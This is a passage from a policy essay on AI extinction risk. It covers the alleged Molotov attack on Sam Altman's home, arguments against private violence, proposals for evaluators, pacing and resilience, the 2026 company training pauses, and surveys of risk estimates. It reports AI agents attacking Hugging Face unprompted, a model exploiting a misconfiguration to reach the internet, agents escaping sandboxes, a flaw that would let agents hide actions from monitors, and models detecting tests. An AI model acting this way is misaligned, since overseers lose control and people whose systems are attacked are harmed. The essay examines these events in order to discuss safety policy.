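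California's charges are heavier. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* lists eight, including two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May. His lawyers have called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and say he was suffering from acute psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but refused to release him, citing public safety and his lengthy preparations.

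In June, police were trying to find out whether a young woman had helped the suspect, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). On 8 July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). That hearing decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

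Reporters soon found a link between the suspect and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI said he had never had a role in the group but had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), the groups warning about AI that condemned the attack included PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 open letter.

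If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was part of this man's motive, which is some support for the claim that such fear can push people towards extreme acts. But one case can't show how often this happens, particularly when the suspect may have been psychotic. The forum posts add little evidence, since there are few of them and a group anyone can join can't choose who reads its messages.

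Altman's response was fairly conciliatory. He had just been the subject of a critical magazine article, and he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". According to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he also called the fear and anxiety about AI justified, welcomed good-faith criticism, and asked people to calm both their rhetoric and their tactics.

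### Whether a consistent believer would turn to violence

Some critics went further and blamed the belief itself. They argued that anyone who really thought a few companies were about to kill everyone would do anything to stop them, so people who publish such warnings are either insincere or inciting murder. Some inferred that the warnings must be false, which is the appeal to consequences again.

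Yudkowsky answers that violence would not stop AI, however certain the danger. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one company, others would buy the chips meant for that company. No researcher has a secret that others couldn't discover a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would therefore slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people. He compares an attack to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child no matter how certain you were of the diagnosis.

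In terms of the five premises, he accepts a very high p but says that r is close to zero, which is enough to refute the charge of inconsistency. People who expected nuclear war after 1945 weren't shown to be insincere by the fact that they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines. They worked for treaties because many countries had reasons to want the bomb.

The comparison with puppies is too easy, though, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI. A commenter on the essay suggested that an attacker may think removing one of the people driving the race would buy time. Another thought the attacker might hope to frighten the rest. Pointing out that Altman is replaceable answers the first idea but not the second, since people may be less willing to take the job if it has become dangerous.

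The better argument against private violence is that it could backfire. Companies can hire guards and stop telling outsiders what they are doing, and governments tend to protect industries under attack. Researchers who worry about safety might leave sooner than those who don't. Legislators considering a ban might hold back to avoid seeming to reward terrorism. These are predictions, but someone can accept them without believing AI is any less dangerous.

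Yudkowsky also points to people who favour rapid AI development and have taunted their opponents for not being violent, and he infers that they expect violence to help their own side. Perhaps some do, but people also taunt each other out of anger or to get attention, so this is weak evidence. He has a stronger reply to the claim that warnings amount to incitement. If one disturbed listener were enough to make a subject off limits, nobody could discuss any serious danger, including that of a police state. It is fair to ask speakers not to encourage violence and to say clearly that they oppose it, as Yudkowsky does.

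### Lawful force and its limits

Critics ask why Yudkowsky accepts airstrikes but rejects private violence, when an airstrike is also violence. He answers that lawful force comes from a few known sources, and that people can learn the rules and avoid it. For example, a person who pays taxes doesn't have to fear the tax collector. Under his proposed treaty, Altman would have to fear force only from the state, and only if he tried to build a superintelligence.

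Predictability is an important difference, but not the only one. A gang could publish a list of forbidden research and attack only those who ignored it. Its violence would be predictable, but nobody would have given it the right to make rules, and nobody could appeal against them. If ten gangs did the same with different lists, nobody could obey them all. A decent state's force is also more acceptable because courts test the evidence, voters can replace the legislators, and an innocent person can get a mistake corrected.

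One commenter on the essay observes that governments can be capricious, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules the king was breaking. Yudkowsky allows for some of this by limiting his claim to well-functioning states and saying that laws can be predictable and unjust. But these exceptions matter for the airstrike, because the people in a rogue data centre might be citizens of a dictatorship who had no say in building it and have no court to protect them.

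### What the research on political violence shows

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially where the police function. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that both kinds had become less successful, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

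These were mass campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or create a new state, so they are a poor comparison for a lone attacker or a movement that wants a treaty. People may also choose violence when their cause is already nearly hopeless, in which case the failures attributed to violence would have happened anyway.

Studies of smaller-scale violence are more relevant. Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the American government's list of terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only 7% of their policy goals. The groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Omar Wasow studied protests by black Americans in the 1960s and estimated that nonviolent protests won white votes for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

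Attacks on American abortion clinics are perhaps the closest parallel, because the attackers also wanted to stop an activity they regarded as mass killing. Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer found that the violence reduced the number of abortions performed in the areas attacked, but that the overall effect was much smaller once they counted women who travelled elsewhere. AI work can move more easily than patients can, and stopping it in one area would not protect people there from a superintelligence built on another continent.

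The evidence on whether violence works is mixed. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cite the American Revolution, and suspect that successful rebels rewrite their history and that journals are reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence. Another replies that we can learn little from old revolutions about countries with modern police. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests probably don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire, and 90% confident that peaceful ones work.

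There is good reason to expect an attack on an AI executive to fail and some reason to expect it to help the companies. But there is no proof that political violence always fails, and someone determined to believe their own case is the exception could cite examples.

### Why private violence would be wrong even if it worked

This is why the case against private violence shouldn't rest on statistics alone. People have a right not to be killed because a stranger has concluded that their work is too dangerous. They keep that right even if the stranger is clever, sincere or correct about the danger. A person who attacks Altman takes it on himself to judge and punish someone who has had no chance to answer the charge. He also endangers a guard, a husband and a small child who aren't building AI.

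The usual exception is self-defence, which permits force against an imminent attack when nothing less would stop it. An executive whose company might one day build a superintelligence isn't carrying out such an attack. One commenter argues that people without recourse can't be expected to hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. But people who fear AI do have recourse, since they can publish, protest, sue, vote and lobby for the bills now before legislators. Recourse means a fair chance to be heard, so people who lose a vote have still had recourse.

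Any permission to kill based on one's own estimate would also apply to everyone else. Someone convinced by Bostrom's point that delaying superintelligence leads to deaths could attack the people who campaign for a halt, just as sincerely and with much the same arithmetic.

States face moral limits too. Even if a treaty permits a government to bomb a data centre, the strike may kill cleaners and technicians who have threatened nobody. The government would at least have to try every milder measure first and warn people early enough for them to leave.

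## Whether milder measures would do, and what worried people support

A government should know what milder measures can achieve before it bans a field of research or bombs a data centre. Amodei's programme is probably the best-known alternative to a halt, and AI companies have begun to try parts of it.

### Evaluators, audits and liability

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators station inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry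 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, described their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

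Evaluators can find what a company has missed, but somebody else has to make the company act. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed.

In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped found the British government's AI Safety Institute and soon left. Krueger raises a deeper objection, that safety testing is immature and gives false assurance, partly because models may detect when they are being tested. If he is right, evaluators could catch a careless company but couldn't certify that a superintelligence was safe.

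Amodei also wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, so that a company couldn't just stop cooperating. Such laws may come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates how slowly political institutions act by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Liability would make companies pay for the harm their AI does, which would give them a reason to be careful even when officials don't know which precautions work. But nobody can sue after extinction, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident reveals that a company was risking a much larger one. Suppose a company caused $1 million of harm by doing something that also had one chance in 10,000 of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The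 expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, so a court could add that amount to the damages. But the court would first have to estimate the chance of the disaster, which may be no easier than estimating p(doom).

### Slowing down together

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

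He changed his mind about speed because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek an agreement with China. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on. While legislators work on it, he wants companies to cooperate voluntarily, and he would keep advanced chips away from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he added a speed limit to prevent AI from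 completely taking over its own improvement.

Amodei's plan goes against large financial interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, and that laboratories and officials fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone. Governments also reacted badly. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's export controls may help the plan win support in Washington, but they also help explain Beijing's suspicion.

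Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the plan but doubted that research itself would slow down. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

An open letter from AI company employees asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, so the tools are not ready yet. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation. The group's longer plan, *AI 2040*, had put international coordination first.

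### Whether slower is safe enough

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, wants a treaty that bans superintelligence. People who share his view object that a slowdown delays superintelligence without making it safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". He therefore sees little benefit in getting other companies to copy them while everyone continues to race.

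The benefit of a two-year delay depends on how hard the safety problem is. Suppose the necessary research will succeed within the next four years and is equally likely to do so at any time in that period. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in two years, a two-year delay raises the chance of having a solution in time from 50% to 100%. If the period is forty years instead, the same delay raises the chance only from 5% to 10%. Amodei's argument works only if something like the first case is true. Krueger thinks the problems could take decades or prove unsolvable for the kinds of AI that companies build now, in which case a short slowdown achieves little.

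Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers Miotti by calling runaway AI a persistent trope of science fiction. That is at most a reason to doubt his estimate of the danger, and it doesn't rebut his point about slowing down. A slowdown could also be a step towards a ban if it gave governments time to set up inspections.

It is also not always obvious which measure is milder. Mattila asked Krueger whether governments could simply require a human to make the important decisions. Krueger replied that this would take unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI on their own computers and a freely available version of each new system tends to appear within about a year. He said that watching what everyone does with every computer would be dangerous and likely to fail. He would rather get rid of the giant data centres, the recent AI chips and the means of making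 more, and let people keep their ordinary computers.

His proposal would ruin the AI industry but might intrude less on everyone else than a rule about human decisions. Mattila isn't persuaded. He thinks such controls would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and that someone who wants to restrict basic freedoms has the burden of proof.

### Safety research and resilience

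Technical research on controlling AI does not threaten anyone's liberty, so it is worth doing even if it removes only a little risk. But it can speed up AI development. Training models on human feedback began as a way of aligning them, and it helped make them reliable enough to sell. Research also protects people only if companies apply the results, which can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

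The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, through measures such as better defences against hacking, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools safely. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, arguing that this would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone depending on a few companies not to fail. They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

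Resilience is useful under almost any estimate of p, and it helps against human criminals as well as AI. But it depends on people surviving the first failures and learning from them. The attack on Hugging Face also counts somewhat against the view that slow adoption protects us, because the agents acted without anyone adopting them first. Still, nobody was hurt, and the people responsible for the affected systems repaired them, which is how resilience should work.

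Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and is a leading advocate of resilience, has a more ambitious version that he calls defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as air filters that stop the spread of disease and software that mathematicians can prove secure. He doesn't trust this to be enough, so in January 2025 he suggested first making users, developers and owners of AI liable for harm. In case that proved too weak, he proposed a fairly extreme measure, giving governments a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. Chips would stop running unless several international bodies all regularly approved their continued use.

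### Whether small accidents are useful warnings

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne worry that milder measures could make a necessary ban less likely. They imagine that safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a system that can evade the old safeguards kills everyone. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should do more to turn accidents into political action, a strategy they call accident leveraging.

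Taken to its limit, this reasoning is alarming. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20%, a ban would halve it, and the destruction of a city of 100,000 people would make a ban 20 percentage points more likely. Allowing the destruction would then reduce the risk of extinction by two percentage points, saving 160 million lives in expectation, so someone who counted only expected deaths would have to allow it.

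In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. The strategy might also fail, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one could come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about automation instead. If AI destroys jobs quickly, they argue, workers around the world might unite to demand a ban. In the short run this could mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies, such as a basic income, that would make it less painful. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could radicalise skilled people or lead to authoritarian government, and that the plan might be self-defeating if the public found out about it.

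Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never supported causing or allowing accidents, only making better use of the ones that happen, though they accept that their strategy might make accidents more likely. They know of no good case in which workers' protests led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and the best counterexample Cappelen and colleagues offer is New Jersey, where drivers still aren't allowed to pump their own petrol. Protests in Europe would also do little to stop AI development in China or the United States, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up.

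This exchange is some evidence that worrying about extinction can lead thoughtful people towards harsh conclusions, although the conclusion here is to withhold help from the unemployed, not to build a police state. Others in the exchange who also take the risk seriously objected.

The conflict between preventing accidents and learning from them may be smaller than it looks. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and has not led to a ban so far, but it helped to change Amodei's mind and led OpenAI to stop some of its work. It did so partly because investigators reconstructed what the agents had done and published their findings. Good monitoring can therefore both prevent harm and supply warnings.

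### The company pauses of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters until it had built safer arrangements. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it planned to release. It had also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its own safety rules. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August.

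Anthropic had found less serious incidents of its own. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said the tests had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

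These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop valuable work without a government forcing it to. But they were short, and each company was responding to trouble in its own systems. OpenAI also decided for itself what to fix and when to start again. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for AI developers, describes four possible schemes:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
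- Developers agree to pause together under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run tests, and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The pauses of 2026 resemble the first scheme. They are weak evidence about a halt lasting years, because the temptation to break it would grow as competitors fell behind or dropped out. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but no outsider could hold the company to that.

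### Ten people's estimates and policies

If high estimates reliably led people to support extreme measures, we would expect people with similar estimates to want similar policies. The table lists ten well-known people and draws on statements they made between 2023 and 2026. Their estimates refer to somewhat different events.

| Person | Estimate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Near certain extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | A worldwide ban, enforced by airstrikes if necessary |
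| David Krueger | Human extinction is "more likely than not" on the current course | Remove AI chips and large AI data centres everywhere |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Slow down, with evaluators and speed limits, but don't stop |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 20% that most people die within ten years of powerful AI | Regulation and safety commitments by companies |
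| Elon Musk | About 20% for "annihilation" | Supports pacing while building frontier AI himself |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% over the coming decades | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Vitalik Buterin | About 10% | Defensive technology and liability, with a cut in compute as a last resort |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | A few percent at most | Signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, and wants an international AI agency |
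| Nora Belrose | About 1% | Opposes a pause |
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid strike | Opposes regulation of AI research |

The two people with the highest estimates of the risk want the most drastic measures and the two with the lowest want the mildest, but there is little pattern in between. Hinton wants to prohibit what Musk is trying to build, though his estimate is no higher than Musk's. Marcus thinks extinction is very unlikely and supported a pause mainly because of other harms, such as disinformation. Christiano wrote in 2023 that a long, enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk much further if the world were united behind it, but he didn't think it was, so he settled for less.

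Ten famous people aren't a representative sample. Journalists tend to quote people with striking opinions, which could make the connection look stronger or weaker than it is. Mowshowitz suggests in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. If so, two people could agree about the danger of superintelligence and still disagree about whether governments need to act this year.

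### What surveys show

The 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median risk of 5% covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues also asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

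Half the researchers put the risk at 5% or more. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that half, at least 15% of all the researchers must have put the risk that high without wanting to slow down.

Public support for a pause extends beyond people who worry about extinction. In a YouGov poll of American adults in April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but only 46% said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. So at least 23% supported a pause without saying they had that concern. They may have been thinking about jobs or fake videos.

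The wording of these questions matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions were written from the perspective of people who fear doom. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

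A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts the number of researchers asked at over 4,000. Only 3% gave priority to existential risks. The two results are compatible, since a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is already happening.

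Surveys of people who specialise in these risks produce higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential security surveyed its participants, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The organisers also asked how the field should divide its resources, but we can learn little from that question about who would support a halt. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one participant distinguished the group that the survey mostly reached from the circles around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, where support for a halt is strongest.

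Surveys can also ask how much risk people would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 American specialists, some of them former senior officials and retired generals or admirals. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. That answer is closer to a judgement about policy than p(doom) is, but people who think the risk has reached their limit can still disagree about what to do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, supported the survey.

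### Why these figures can't settle what causes what

If a better survey found that people with higher risk estimates were much more likely to support a halt, the estimates might not be the reason. Someone who already distrusted technology companies might support a halt and also find stories of disaster easier to believe. People also pick up both opinions from friends and colleagues, so a group could hold them together even if neither caused the other.

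Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Such warnings can therefore change beliefs about the danger, but the experiment doesn't show whether they make people want a police state.

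The pandemic experiments came closer to that question because they measured willingness to give up rights. A similar test for AI would give a randomly chosen group a credible argument that the risk of extinction is high. It would then ask everyone, in separate questions, whether they support safety audits, inspections of data centres, bans on publishing research, and surveillance of the public. If the argument raised support for audits and inspections but not for bans or surveillance, the fear that high estimates lead to tyranny would look exaggerated. If it raised support for all four, critics would have a strong case that people who publicise such estimates need to be more careful.
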